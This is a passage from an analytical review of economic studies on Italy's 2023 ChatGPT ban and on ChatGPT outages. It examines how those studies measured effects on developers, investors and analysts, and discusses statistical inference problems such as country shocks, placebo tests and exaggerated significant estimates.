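Kreitmeir and Raschky's 2024 results also depend on a straight-line trend that can differ between Italy and the other countries. Without that trend, the overall rise in output becomes 1.16 points (standard error 0.43), a significant increase of 5%. The fall in closed issues shrinks from 0.45 points to 0.05 and is no longer significant. Kreitmeir and Raschky describe their estimates as stable when they leave the trend out, but two of the main overall findings change.

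The regression estimates the trend from only eight days of data. Between Monday and Thursday, Italians became slightly more likely to close issues relative to users elsewhere. The regression extends this increase from one week to the next and so predicts a rise of 0.40 points. The actual change was −0.05, which is 0.45 points below the prediction, so the reported effect is −0.45. If Italians tend to close more issues later in the week, the pattern would start again each Monday. There would then be no reason to expect a rise, and the ban would have had almost no effect on closed issues.

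As a further check, Kreitmeir and Raschky gave each comparison country its own trend, and every estimate stayed the same to the fourth decimal place. The estimates could not have changed, because Italy already had a separate trend.

The choice of comparison countries is harder to assess. Kreitmeir and Raschky chose EU members that share a land or sea border with Italy, while Bonabi and colleagues chose countries with similar incomes, regulations and use of English. France is in all three comparison groups, so an event there, such as that spring's pension strikes, could bias all three studies.

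### Did beginners gain or lose?

The sharpest disagreement is about inexperienced developers. Bonabi and colleagues estimate that novices' productivity fell by 15.2% during the ban, while Kreitmeir and Raschky find that less experienced users became more active. Bonabi and colleagues define novices as the quarter of users with the newest accounts, whereas Kreitmeir and Raschky's group includes everyone who had joined in roughly the previous six years, about half of their sample. These different definitions do not explain the opposite results, since productivity also fell by 5% in Bonabi and colleagues' intermediate group, though not significantly. Both studies use account age to measure experience, so a veteran programmer who had just joined GitHub would count as a beginner.

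Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT gave beginners wrong answers that they could not recognise as wrong. They cite a study in which 52% of ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions were incorrect, and users overlooked the errors 39% of the time. Unnoticed errors are a plausible reason for beginners to do better without ChatGPT.

But their evidence that the *quality* of beginners' work improved is weak. They measure quality as the share of a user's closed pull requests that the project accepted. The low average of this measure indicates that days without any closed pull request count as zero, so it mostly reflects whether a user had any pull request merged. The estimated effect on that outcome is the same, 1.18 points. A different ratio, based on pull requests that users opened, rose by only 0.37 points, with a standard error of 0.24. The time between less experienced users' first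 and last action of the day also increased by about eight minutes, so some of them may have worked longer.

After ChatGPT returned, the novices in Bonabi and colleagues' study were still 8.5% less productive than they had been earlier, though this estimate is significant only at the 10% level. The researchers interpret the result as lasting disruption. It could also mean that new Italian users' productivity was already following a different trend from that of new users in France and Portugal, perhaps because many were students with a different academic calendar.

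### Many outcomes from one ban

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) report 40 estimates in their main table, covering ten outcomes for four overlapping groups of users. Because they test so many results, they also report p-values corrected with the Romano–Wolf method, which resamples the data to estimate how extreme the largest of those results would be by chance. After the correction, the p-values for less experienced users' output range from 0.085 to 0.179, depending on the measure of output, and the p-value for the overall fall in closed issues is 0.083. Two results for less experienced users remain significant at the 5% level, the rise in the merge measure and the rise in lines added per merged pull request. Both outcomes had moved in the opposite direction in the placebo test for the week before the ban, so an unusual baseline could explain these rises.

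Bonabi and colleagues report no such correction. They also split programming languages into seven groups and estimate changes in how many new languages intermediate users took up in each group. The results range from a fall of 64.5% for specialised languages to a statistically insignificant rise of 121.5% for scientific ones. This wide range suggests that each group has too little data to estimate the size of any effect with much precision.

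Bonabi and colleagues present the 9.6% rise in knowledge sharing as a benefit of access to ChatGPT, but it compares the four weeks after the ban with the eight weeks before it, and Italians had ChatGPT in both periods. During the ban itself, knowledge sharing was only 2.8% lower than before, a difference that was not statistically significant. The largest weekly increase, 21%, came in the third week after access returned. Bonabi and colleagues suggest that developers used the time ChatGPT saved them to help others, but this doesn't explain why they helped more than they had before the ban.

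Other researchers have used the same four weeks to study different outcomes. Gu and Spann (2025), in *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Consumer Reviews*, study how many product reviews people write. Each additional outcome is another chance to mistake something else that happened in Italy that April for an effect of the ban, and no team's correction for multiple testing covers the tests that other teams ran.

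### VPNs and the "lower bound"

Many Italians looked for ways around the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky compared Google's index of VPN-related searches in Italy with a synthetic control built from other EU countries. The index was 52 points higher than expected on Monday 3 April, the first working day of the ban, and averaged 21 points higher over the working week. They describe these as percentage points of search share, but Google scales the index relative to its peak, so the figures do not measure the share of all searches. Use of Tor bridges, unlisted entry points that are harder to block, rose by roughly a tenth, while ordinary Tor use hardly changed.

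These data show that people tried to get around the ban, but not how many developers succeeded. Searches for VPNs faded within days, which could mean that people had found one or had given up. Many employers also prohibit VPNs and Tor on their networks.

Kreitmeir and Raschky respond that circumvention makes their 2024 estimates a lower bound, because the effect would have been larger if nobody had kept access. This is correct if losing ChatGPT affects everyone in the same direction and people who use a VPN carry on exactly as before. Their own results conflict with the first condition. For example, if losing ChatGPT raises beginners' output by 4 units and lowers experts' output by 4, and the two groups are equally large, the average effect is zero. If half the experts then use a VPN, the experts' average loss falls to 2 and circumvention creates an apparent overall gain of 1.

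The second condition conflicts with their first paper, which attributed the fall in releases to the time developers spent getting around the ban. If so, circumvention added to the measured loss, and the estimate overstates what ChatGPT contributed to developers' work. It could still be correct as the total effect of the ban, which includes time lost to installing a VPN. The estimate is also a lower bound only if there is no other bias, and the tests for Easter and the preceding week leave that in doubt.

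Bonabi and colleagues make a similar argument and test it by limiting the analysis to the first week, when they assume few people had a VPN yet. This is where they find the fall of 8.7%. But searches for VPNs peaked at the start of that week. The fall may be larger because more developers were without ChatGPT, or because they were busy trying to get it back.

### Share prices

Bertomeu and colleagues studied how much investors thought the ban would cost. They matched 228 listed Italian firms with firms of similar size and profitability in the same industries elsewhere in the EU or in Britain. They classified industries as more or less exposed to ChatGPT, using an existing measure of how far it could do or speed up the tasks in each industry's occupations. The measure covers potential use, because the researchers did not know which firms had been using ChatGPT. The highly exposed group consists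 of information businesses and professional, scientific and technical services. Finance also scores high, but the researchers left it out of the main analysis because of turmoil at European banks that spring.

Between 31 March and 28 April, highly exposed firms underperformed other firms by about 4 percentage points in Italy and outperformed them by 4.7 points in the comparison countries. The estimated effect is the difference, 8.7 points, so more than half of it comes from gains abroad. Those gains should be included only if exposed Italian firms would have shared them without the ban.

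As a placebo test, Bertomeu and colleagues looked at August 2022, when the credit-rating agency Moody's lowered its outlook for Italy's debt. Exposed firms did not underperform then, which is evidence that they don't simply react more strongly to any bad news about Italy. Because investors might have expected other EU countries to copy the ban, the researchers also repeated the analysis using only British firms for comparison and found similar results.

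The estimate is far too large to be the value of four weeks of lost work. If a firm is worth 15 years of profits, losing all its profits for four weeks would reduce its value by only about 0.5%. If the ban caused the fall, investors must mainly have been worried about longer or repeated restrictions in Italy. Bertomeu and colleagues offer a similar explanation for why the exposed firms did not recover in the two months after ChatGPT returned. In their data, most of the fall came after the first three days, which makes it more likely that unrelated news contributed.

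A university press release about the research by Bertomeu and colleagues, *A cautionary tale* (Savat, 2023), is subtitled *How Italy's ChatGPT ban hurt businesses, economy*. The study found no significant change in the Italian stock market as a whole. Bertomeu and colleagues warn that their results concern the possible long-term costs of restricting AI, not the damage the ban actually did to the Italian economy.

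Their evidence on financial analysts comes closer to showing the direct effect of losing access. They compared analysts in Italy with analysts elsewhere who covered the same Italian firms, so news about a firm affected both groups. During the ban, those in Italy issued 0.14 fewer forecasts per person each month, compared with an average of about 0.4. The comparison does not account for differences in national holidays, which could also have reduced forecasts in April. The published version, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2025), *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, adds evidence from AI-text detection software that analysts in Italy used AI less during the ban. The GitHub studies lack such a check.

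### The ChatGPT of 2023

The episode clearly shows that within days of a national ban on an online AI system, many people look for ways around it. The evidence also makes it very unlikely that Italian developers' public output collapsed. Neither of the larger GitHub studies found an overall fall of more than 9%, though both probably understate their uncertainty because they compare only three or four countries.

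A rough calculation helps to judge whether the smaller falls are plausible. Bonabi and colleagues cite field experiments in which access to GitHub Copilot increased the number of tasks developers completed by about 26%. Losing a gain of that size would reduce output by about 21%, so for the total to fall by 6.4%, the people who lost it would have to account for about 31% of Italian output. That is a lot for a four-month-old product, but not impossible. For the 15.2% fall among novices, the share would have to be 74%, unless ChatGPT helped them much more than Copilot helped the developers in those experiments. A loss of this size could not produce a 50% fall even if it affected everyone.

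Copilot stayed available in Italy, so the studies estimate the effect of losing ChatGPT while keeping another AI coding tool. Bonabi and colleagues tested whether developers switched to Copilot. Productivity fell by 5.2% in projects written entirely in languages that Copilot fully supported and by 8.5% in projects that used only other languages. They conclude that developers did not switch substantially, but switching would also produce a smaller fall in the supported languages, and the estimates are too imprecise to establish whether it happened. Other substitutes were scarce. Kreitmeir and Raschky list Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude as alternatives, but Google did not launch Bard in the EU until July 2023, and Anthropic did not release the Claude assistant in Europe until May 2024.

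During the ban, Copilot could only complete code, and its chat version did not become generally available until December 2023. Developers in Italy therefore lost their main tool for discussing a bug with an AI system when OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there. The Italian estimates cannot be applied to the suspension of Fable 5, because both the lost model and the best remaining substitute were different.

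## How much one short episode can show

In their 2024 study of Italy's ban, Kreitmeir and Raschky calculated standard errors as if the 36,358 developers were independent of one another. That is reasonable for chance events such as an illness or a personal deadline, but it leaves out national events such as strikes, which do not average out no matter how many Italians are in the data.

### Shocks that a whole country shares

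Bertrand, Duflo and Mullainathan (2004), in *How Much Should We Trust Differences-in-Differences Estimates?*, measured how much shared shocks matter by estimating the effects of made-up laws. They took the wages of about 540,000 American women from 1979 to 1999, picked 25 states and a starting year at random, and estimated the effect of a law as if those states had passed it that year. They repeated this at least 200 times. A sound test at the 5% level should find an effect in about 5% of the runs. When the standard errors treated the women as independent, the test found an effect in 67.5%. Allowing women in the same state and year to share a shock lowered the figure to 44%, and most of the remaining excess came from autocorrelation, because a state's shocks lasted for several years. They also surveyed 92 published difference-in-differences papers. In 80 of them the data were more detailed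 than the policy, as with individual wages and a state law, and only 36 of those dealt with the shared shocks.

Italy's ban covered only one country, far fewer than the 25 states covered by the invented laws. Conley and Taber (2011), in *Inference with "Difference in Differences" with a Small Number of Policy Changes*, show that with a single affected group, the estimate equals the true effect plus that group's own noise, which adding comparison groups does not reduce. Their example is a scholarship programme that began in Georgia in 1993. Using data on 34,902 young people in Georgia and 41 comparison areas, they estimated that the programme raised college enrolment by 7.8 percentage points. Standard errors grouped by state gave a 95% confidence interval from 5.8 to 9.7. Conley and Taber's own method, which uses changes in the comparison areas to judge how large Georgia's noise might be,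 gave an interval from −1.0 to 20.7.

Grouping errors by state is the usual remedy for shared shocks, so it may seem odd that it produced such a narrow interval. Alvarez, Ferman and Wüthrich (2025), in *Inference with few treated units*, explain why. The variance of the difference between N1 affected groups and N0 comparison groups is:

V = σ1²/N1 + σ0²/N0

Here σ1 and σ0 are the typical sizes of the noise in an affected group and a comparison group. Standard software estimates σ1 from how far the affected groups lie from their own average. With only one affected group, that distance is always zero, so the software sets σ1 to zero and leaves out the largest source of error. In a simulation with one affected group and 100 comparison groups, the true variance was 99 times the average estimate, and the test found a non-existent effect 84% of the time. With five affected groups, it still found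 one 15% of the time. Alvarez and colleagues advise researchers with one affected group not to report these standard errors.

### The Italian estimate recalculated

One of Kreitmeir and Raschky's measures of output is the share of developers who committed code or worked on a pull request on a given day. Among less experienced Italian developers, this share rose by 2.16 percentage points during the ban, with a standard error of 1.07. That gives a t-statistic of 2.02, just above the 1.96 needed for significance at the 5% level.

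Now suppose that activity in each country also shifts from one week to the next for reasons of its own, by an amount with standard deviation s. Italy's shift enters the estimate in full. If three comparison countries count equally, the average of their shifts adds a variance of s²/3, so the standard error becomes:

√(1.07² + s² + s²/3)

The table applies this formula to the result for less experienced users and to the result for all users from the analysis without a separate trend for Italy. The result for all users is a rise of 1.16 points, with a standard error of 0.43.

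| Assumed country shock, s | Less experienced users: standard error | t | All users, no trend: standard error | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.07 | 2.0 | 0.43 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 points | 1.22 | 1.8 | 0.72 | 1.6 |
| 1 point | 1.57 | 1.4 | 1.23 | 0.9 |

These shock sizes are assumptions, and nobody has estimated the real ones. Even with s at 0.23 points, about 1% of these users' average activity, the first result is no longer significant. Shocks weaken the seemingly more secure second result even more, because a larger sample reduces only the part of the error that comes from individual users. If s were 1 point, data on every developer in all four countries would still leave a standard error of 1.15, and a rise of 2.16 points would not be significant. Raising the number of comparison countries from 3 to 24 would only lower that standard error to 1.02.

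Data from earlier weeks can replace the assumption with an estimate. A researcher would run the same regression on many pairs of neighbouring weeks in which Italy restricted nothing. The standard deviation of those results would include both chance variation among individuals and country shocks, so it could serve as the standard error. If it were 1.5 points, for example, the t-statistic for less experienced users would be 1.4. The data exist, since Kreitmeir and Raschky used GitHub records going back to 2011 to identify people who had contributed to software packages. For this outcome they report only two such placebo runs (−0.28 points for the week before the ban and +1.52 for the weeks before Easter 2022), which is far too few to estimate a standard deviation.

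Comparing groups within Italy also helps deal with national shocks, because a strike that reduces beginners' and experienced users' activity equally doesn't change the difference between them. Activity among experienced Italian users changed by −0.20 points (standard error 1.06), and the two groups' responses differed by 2.36 points, with a standard error of about 1.5 and a t-statistic of 1.6. For Kreitmeir and Raschky's two other measures of output, the t-statistics are 1.8 and 1.5. The difference is significant for the share of pull requests merged, with a t-statistic of 2.4, but that measure also moved in the placebo week. The evidence that the two groups responded differently is therefore weaker than it seems when one group's result is significant and the other's is not. The comparison also doesn't remove shocks that mainly affect beginners, such as a university exam period.

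### Ranking the affected country among the others

A permutation test ranks the restricted country's result among placebo results, which come from treating each comparison country in turn as if it had been restricted. This is the placebo test used with synthetic controls. The p-value is the share of all the countries, including the restricted one, with a result at least as far from zero as the restricted country's. The test does not require an estimate of the shock size.

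Suppose activity rose by 2.1 points in the country with the ban and changed by −0.3, 0 and +0.3 points in three others. The estimated effect is the change in the country with the ban minus the average change in the other three, or 2.1 points. Repeating the calculation as if each of the other countries had imposed the ban instead gives −1.1, −0.7 and −0.3. The real estimate is the most extreme of the four, so the p-value is 1/4. It would also be 1/4 if activity had risen by 50 points. With only three comparison countries, this test can't produce a significant result, however large the effect.

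With 25 countries in total, the smallest possible p-value is 1/25, or 0.04, and Italy would reach it only if its change were the most extreme. If one other country had a more extreme change, the p-value would rise to 0.08. Kreitmeir and Raschky had data on VPN searches and Tor use for 25 EU countries, so such a test was possible for circumvention. Alvarez and colleagues say a test at the 5% level needs at least 20 comparison units. Many of the best-known synthetic control studies have one affected unit and few comparison units, according to *Inference for Synthetic Controls via Refined Placebo Tests* (2024).

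A second affected country helps more than many extra comparison countries. There are 28 ways to choose two countries out of eight, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/28, compared with 1/25 when one country out of 25 is affected.

Bertrand and colleagues recommend a test of this kind, based on the estimates from invented laws, and report that it works well at any sample size, meaning that it does not raise false alarms too often. A test can avoid frequent false alarms and still have no chance of detecting a real effect, as the example with four countries shows.

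The ranking is clearly justified when a lottery chose the affected country. Otherwise the researcher has to assume that the affected country's ordinary ups and downs are about as large as those of the other countries. Malta has far fewer developers than Italy, so its averages probably vary more. Including Malta in the comparison would make a real effect in Italy harder to detect. If Malta were the country with the ban, comparing it with France and Germany could make an ordinary change look like an effect. Alvarez and colleagues describe a correction that estimates how noise varies with population and rescales each country's change, but it needs many comparison countries.

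### Earlier dates as placebos

Researchers can also keep the country fixed and vary the date. Chernozhukov, Wüthrich and Zhu (2017), in *An Exact and Robust Conformal Inference Method for Counterfactual and Synthetic Controls*, developed a version of this for one affected unit and a restriction that is short compared with the period before it. The method, called conformal inference, has five steps:

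1. Assume a value for the effect, such as zero.
2. Subtract that effect from the outcomes during the restriction, which gives the outcomes that would have occurred without it if the assumption is right.
3. Fit the counterfactual model, such as a synthetic control, to all periods, including the restricted ones.
4. Compare the model's errors during the restriction with its errors in other periods. The p-value is the share of periods with errors at least as large, counting the restriction itself.
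5. Repeat for other assumed effects. The confidence interval contains every effect that the test does not reject.

A simple example is the weekly gap in output between an affected country and a comparison country. The gap is 1, −2, 0, 2, −1, 1, −1, 2 and −2 in nine ordinary weeks and −10 in the restricted week. The model is just the average gap.

If the effect is zero, the average gap over all ten weeks is −1. The restricted week is 9 units from that average and no other week is more than 3 units away, so the p-value is 0.1. If the effect is −8, the restricted week would have had a gap of −2 without the restriction, and the average becomes −0.2. The restricted week is then 1.8 units from the average and five of the ten weeks are at least that far away, so the p-value is 0.5. Repeating this test for every possible effect gives a 90% confidence interval from −12.5 to −7.5. Ten weeks are too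 few for a 95% interval with finite ends, because the p-value never falls below 0.1.

When a restriction lasts several weeks, the researcher adds up the sizes of the errors during it and compares the total with that of every other run of the same length. Runs can continue from the end of the series to its start, so there are as many runs as weeks. With the 16 weeks of data that Bonabi and colleagues used for Italy, the smallest possible p-value is 1/16, or about 0.06, so this test would need at least four more weeks to reach the 5% level. If errors in different weeks are unrelated, the researcher can shuffle single weeks instead, and there are 1,820 ways to choose 4 weeks out of 16. When errors are related, only the comparison of runs is valid, and its p-value is an approximation that improves as the series gets longer relative to the restriction.

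Step 3 fits the counterfactual to the restricted weeks as well as the earlier ones, although researchers normally use only the period before the restriction. A flexible model fits the weeks used to estimate it better than new weeks, so if it were fitted only to the earlier weeks, the restricted weeks would stand out even if the restriction had no effect. In simulations with 19 earlier periods and 50 comparison units, Chernozhukov and colleagues found that the usual approach rejected a true assumption far too often, while theirs had an error rate close to the intended one.

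Using earlier dates avoids the problem of Malta, because the only noise involved is Italy's own. But it assumes that chance errors in the restricted weeks come from the same distribution as those in the other weeks, which may well be false for the week before Easter. A placebo test, whether over countries or over dates, shows only how rarely a change that large occurs without a ban. It can't separate the effect of a ban from that of a strike in the same week.

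These methods can disagree, and the right one depends on which assumption is most believable. Alvarez and colleagues suggest that researchers who find several methods reasonable can report the largest p-value. This cautious choice keeps false alarms at or below the stated rate as long as at least one of the methods is valid.

### The smallest effect a study can detect

The minimum detectable effect is about 2.8 times the standard error. To be significant at the 5% level, an estimate must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. By chance, an estimate falls more than 0.84 standard errors below the true value 20% of the time. A true effect of 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors therefore gives a significant result 80% of the time.

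Kreitmeir and Raschky's overall estimate for Italy, a rise of 0.62 points, has a standard error of 0.76. The minimum detectable effect is therefore 2.1 points, or 9% of the average. A study this precise would miss a true loss of 6% more than half the time, so a non-significant result does not by itself rule out such a loss. Country shocks of 0.5 points would raise the minimum to 12% of the average, and shocks of 1 point to 17%.

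Researchers should do this calculation before they collect any data on the outcome, because it can show that a study isn't worth running as planned. If one developer in ten relied on ChatGPT and losing it made them a fifth less active, total activity would fall by 2%. With four countries and country shocks of 0.5 points, the minimum detectable effect is at least 7%, even with data on every developer.

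### Why significant results can be too large

A weak study will sometimes produce a significant result, but that result is likely to exaggerate the effect. With a standard error of 1.07 points, an estimate must be at least 2.1 points to be significant, even if the true effect is tiny. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and John Carlin (2014) called this exaggeration a type M (magnitude) error, and a significant estimate with the wrong sign a type S (sign) error. The next table shows how common both would be for less experienced Italian users at different true effects, if the published standard error were correct.

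| True effect | Chance of a significant result | Average size of the significant estimates | Share of them with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 8% | 2.6 points | 10% |
| 1 point | 15% | 2.7 points | 1% |
| 2 points | 46% | 2.9 points | almost none |
| 3 points | 80% | 3.4 points | almost none |

If the true effect were 0.5 points, or about 2% of the average, a statistically significant estimate would be five times too large. If it were 3 points, close to the minimum detectable effect, a significant estimate would be only about 12% too large. The published estimate of 2.16 points could therefore be roughly right if ChatGPT had a large effect on these developers, but it is probably much too high if the effect was modest.

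Sign errors are more common when the standard error leaves out country shocks. Suppose the true effect is 0.5 points and each country has shocks of 1 point, but the researcher still uses the standard error of 1.07. About 20% of such studies would find a significant effect, and a quarter of those effects would have the wrong sign. A ban that slightly raised beginners' output could then appear to have cut it. Two studies of the same ban could even find significant effects in opposite directions with no mistake in the calculations.

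Choosing what to report after seeing the results has a similar effect. If a researcher examines ten independent outcomes and the restriction affected none of them, the largest estimate will typically be about 1.8 standard errors from zero. Kreitmeir and Raschky define output in three ways. For less experienced users, the estimates are 1.93, 2.16 and 2.03 points, and only the 2.16 is significant at the 5% level. A paper that used only one of these measures could have reported the result as significant or not, depending on which one it used, although the measures overlap heavily and so don't provide three independent chances of a significant result.

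The same goes for the length of the period. The estimated rise in less experienced users' activity was about 10% for the first two working days of the ban and then shrank. A study of those two days would have reported a larger effect than a study of the whole week, and either period is defensible. Kreitmeir and Raschky corrected for the number of tests, but that correction covers only the outcomes and groups in the published table. It doesn't cover periods and definitions that a researcher considered and dropped, or would have considered if the first results had looked different.

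### How to report a null result

"The ban had no significant effect" could describe a precise estimate near zero or a study too weak to find anything. A reader can tell which only from the confidence interval, preferably in units that allow a comparison with effects that would matter. For all Italian users, the interval depends on the assumed country shocks:

| Assumed country shock | Standard error | 95% interval for the change in activity |
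|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76 points | −4% to +9% |
| 0.5 points | 0.95 points | −5% to +11% |
| 1 point | 1.38 points | −9% to +14% |

A loss of 6% lies outside the first two intervals and inside the third. The change occurs at a shock of about 0.6 points. Excluding a 6% loss is consistent with the earlier calculation that the study would probably miss a loss of that size. The minimum detectable effect depends only on precision, whereas the interval also depends on the estimate, which turned out to be positive. After the data are collected, the interval is the better guide to which effects remain plausible.

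Activity rose by an estimated 2.7%. The data exclude a fall of more than about 4% if national shocks were negligible, but only a fall of more than about 9% if those shocks were as large as 1 point. A careful report of this result would include the estimate and both limits, and would specify that the outcome is the share of active developers. Bonabi and colleagues found a 6.4% fall in the number of contributions, which is a different outcome, so this result cannot refute theirs.

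The report should also say that the interval is for all developers, including those who never used ChatGPT. If a tenth of them relied on it and the ban did not affect the rest, even the narrowest interval in the table is consistent with a loss of nearly 40% among that tenth.

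## What repeated outages reveal

Italy has banned ChatGPT only once, but researchers can average over its many outages to reduce the error caused by other events on the same days. If those events typically throw the estimate from one outage off by 10%, the average over 21 unrelated outages will typically be off by 10%/√21, or about 2.2%. Outages also start without warning, so users can't prepare for them, and status pages list their start and end times to the minute. Most of the research so far is about share trading, because stock exchanges record the exact time of every trade.

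### The matched-window design

*When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (Xiaoxue He, 2026) uses ChatGPT outages to study retail investors (private individuals) in the United States. In 2023 and 2024, 21 full outages overlapped with US trading hours, for 16 to 390 minutes each. The study divides each outage into five-minute intervals and compares trading in each stock with its trading at the same time of day on the previous five trading days.

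On Monday 20 March 2023, for example, ChatGPT failed at 12:41 New York time and was still down when the market closed at 16:00, which gives 40 intervals. The comparison uses the same 40 intervals on 13, 14, 16 and 17 March, leaving out 15 March because ChatGPT had another outage that day. Matching by time of day matters because trading is usually heaviest near the opening and the close.

Exchange records don't show who made a trade. But brokers often give retail customers a price a fraction of a cent better than the market's, and He uses these prices to identify their trades. The final sample has 1.56 million observations of 2,340 stocks. The standard errors allow for news and other shocks that affect all stocks on the same day. The table gives, as percentages of the average, the main results and those of a placebo test that moves each outage to the day before.

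| Retail trading per stock in five minutes | Average | Change during outages (95% interval) | Placebo, one day earlier (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares traded | about 7,900 | −5.6% (−10.3 to −0.8) | −2.4% (−5.9 to +1.1) |
| Number of trades | 65 | −6.3% (−11.4 to −1.2) | −3.6% (−7.9 to +0.7) |

He concludes from the insignificant placebo results that the fall is unique to real outages. That conclusion is too strong, because the placebo estimates are about half as large as the main ones. For shares traded, the two estimates differ by 3.2 percentage points, with a standard error of roughly 3, so the difference between the outage and the day before it isn't statistically significant. Trading may already have been slowing down when some of the outages began. The placebo analysis also has the same number of observations as the main one, which suggests that it counts the outage days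 as normal days. If so, low trading on those days makes the day before look less unusual than it was.

### Turbulent baselines

Some of the comparison days were unusual. Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023, so the baseline for the 20 March outage is a week of banking panic. The baseline for the 26 December 2024 outage, which began at 14:00, includes 18 December, when the US central bank announced an interest-rate decision at 14:00 and share prices then fell by almost 3%. Heavy trading on the comparison days makes normal trading during an outage look low.

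To check whether economic announcements affect the results, the study drops four outages that fell on the same day as an announcement, but this check doesn't cover announcements on other days. Adjusting for each stock's volatility (how much its price moves) should also remove part of the problem. But the study finds that volatility fell by 9% during outages, so this adjustment may also remove part of the real effect.

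Odd baselines may not average out over the 21 outages, because longer outages contain more intervals and so count for more. The five longest, including the one on 20 March, make up 57% of the total outage time, and the one on 26 December adds another 6%, so a few unusual weeks can shape the whole result. A better test would run the whole analysis on 21 windows without outages, matched to the real ones in length and time of day, and repeat this a thousand times, picking new windows each time. It would then rank the result for the real outages among the thousand.

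### Other studies of trading

An earlier study, *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025), found a similar fall for investors in general. It used eight major outages between February and August 2023, which lasted from about 18 minutes to four hours. Two articles from the researchers' university give different estimates of the fall. Chong's *Generative AI and the stock market* puts it at roughly 10% of average trading volume, and Lee's *Accounting for AI in the stock market* puts it at roughly 6%.

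According to Chong, trading did not fall markedly until about 30 minutes into an outage. This suggests investors used ChatGPT to digest information rather than to place orders. The delay also means the average fall depends on how long the outage lasts. If trading is unchanged for the first half hour and then falls by 8%, the average fall is 4% in a one-hour outage and 6% in a two-hour one.

Cheng and colleagues also found a larger fall for companies that had released news just before or during the outage. This is stronger evidence than the overall fall, because a quiet market day should affect companies with and without news alike. The later study by He is only partly independent confirmation, since almost two-thirds of its outage time comes from the same seven months of 2023.

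The researchers disagree about whether the missing trades would have made share prices more accurate. Both studies found that individual trades moved prices less during outages. Cheng and colleagues infer that informed trading fell, and conclude that ChatGPT helps share prices reflect companies' true value in the long run. In the other study, He argues that ChatGPT makes investors act alike and overreact. Within industries, the strongest common movement in share prices explained 14.1% of their variation during outages and 20.8% on the comparison days. But lower volume, smaller price swings and weaker common movement are also typical of calm days, so the turbulent baselines could account for part of this pattern.

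*ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (WashU Olin, 2025) reports that retail investors began to trade in line with the sentiment AI systems extracted from company information after ChatGPT's release, and that this alignment fell during outages. A calm day is a less obvious explanation for this result.

### Why outages are not quite random

These studies assume that outages are unrelated to how much people would otherwise have traded or worked. Of the 21 outages, 11 have identified causes, including software bugs, login faults and a power failure at a data centre, none of which plausibly depends on the stock market. The causes of the other ten are unknown.

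The main worry is that outages may coincide with high demand, which can hide their effect on output. ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* reports an analysis of Downdetector, a website where users report faults. The analysis found that Claude's disruptions clustered around surges in demand and releases of new models. Suppose developers finish 100 tasks in an ordinary hour and 120 in a busy one, and losing their AI tool reduces their output by 10%. If the tool fails in a busy hour, they finish 108 tasks, and a comparison with ordinary hours shows a gain of 8%.

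Heavy traffic doesn't always come from users. On 19 February 2025, ChatGPT produced errors and blank responses for 91 minutes. OpenAI's *Elevated errors for ChatGPT* (2025) attributes the outage to a misconfigured internal experiment, which caused a surge in traffic that overwhelmed the company's servers. The outage's timing was therefore probably unrelated to how busy people were.

But the outage did not affect everyone equally. To stabilise the system, OpenAI temporarily turned away free users, and paid users regained access gradually as capacity returned. A study that treats all 91 minutes as a complete loss of access will underestimate the effect of losing ChatGPT, especially if paying customers rely on it most. Researchers can't easily correct for this, because OpenAI publishes only average availability across subscription tiers, models and types of error. Restricting a study to full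 outages, as He does, reduces the problem.

Outages have also become more common. The same Downdetector data show 51 days of high disruption in the first quarter of 2026, up from 6 a year earlier, according to IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Ookla*. Researchers now have more outages to average, but the five days before each one are more likely to include another.

There seems to be no comparable study of outages for coding, although software development is among the main uses of AI. One obstacle is that the AI tool and the record of developers' work can fail together. On 2 February 2026, a fault took down both GitHub Copilot's coding agent and Actions, the service that many projects use to test and publish code automatically (GitHub, 2026). Either failure could explain a drop in finished work that day. GitHub also fails under heavy demand. According to Engadget's *GitHub says commits have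 doubled in the last four months*, the company attributed an outage of more than seven hours to a new peak in traffic, after monthly commits had doubled in four months to 2.9 billion.

### When several services fail together

On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had overlapping outages. OECD's *Simultaneous Outages Hit Major AI Chatbots Globally* (2026) counts Gemini as a fourth, while *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* (Ticong, 2026) mentions only that Gemini users reported problems. The difference matters for a study of that day because, if Gemini was working, many people still had a substitute.

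Researchers can use an outage of ChatGPT alone to estimate the effect of losing ChatGPT while its rivals remain available. When all the major services fail, the estimate comes closer to the effect of losing chatbots altogether. If output fell by 4% in the first case and by 10% in the second, access to rivals would be preventing a loss of 6 percentage points when only ChatGPT is down. This holds only if the outages are otherwise alike, and a joint failure often has a cause that disrupts other services too. In November 2025, a fault at the internet company Cloudflare disrupted ChatGPT along with many other online services, some of which people needed for their work.

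Users who leave one service can also overload the next. ChatGPT, Claude and the AI search engine Perplexity all failed on 4 June 2024, and Perplexity blamed a surge in requests, according to Tech Newsday's *AI meltdown*. That day's ChatGPT outage is one of 21 outages in the study by He, which describes its estimates as a lower bound because some investors may have switched to Claude or Gemini. At best, such switching makes the estimates a lower bound on the effect of losing all AI tools, not on the effect of losing ChatGPT alone.

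Newer research uses outages at several companies. LeCompte's *Do LLM Outages Affect the Stock Market?* describes a March 2026 paper by Lu, Xu and Vulicevic on how share prices react to news with and without outages of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

### Measuring where users go

Trading records can show that activity fell, but not what ChatGPT's users did instead. Research on a social media outage shows how to measure this. Meta's Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp went offline worldwide for about six hours on 4 October 2021. *User Behavior in Digital Markets* (Valet, 2026) uses data from panels of people in the United States and Spain whose devices recorded, minute by minute, which services they used.

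The key quantity is the substitution rate, which is the extra time people spend on another service divided by the time they lose on the one that failed. Suppose a group would normally have spent 100 minutes on Meta's services during the outage. If they spend 15 more minutes than usual on other messaging services and 10 more on streaming, the rates are 15% and 10%. The other 75 minutes go to activities away from the device.

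In the real data, rival social media and messaging services gained the largest share of the lost time. Streaming, calls and news also gained time in at least one of the two countries. People spent much of the lost time off their devices, especially in the United States. Those who already used alternatives switched at roughly ten times the rate of those who didn't.

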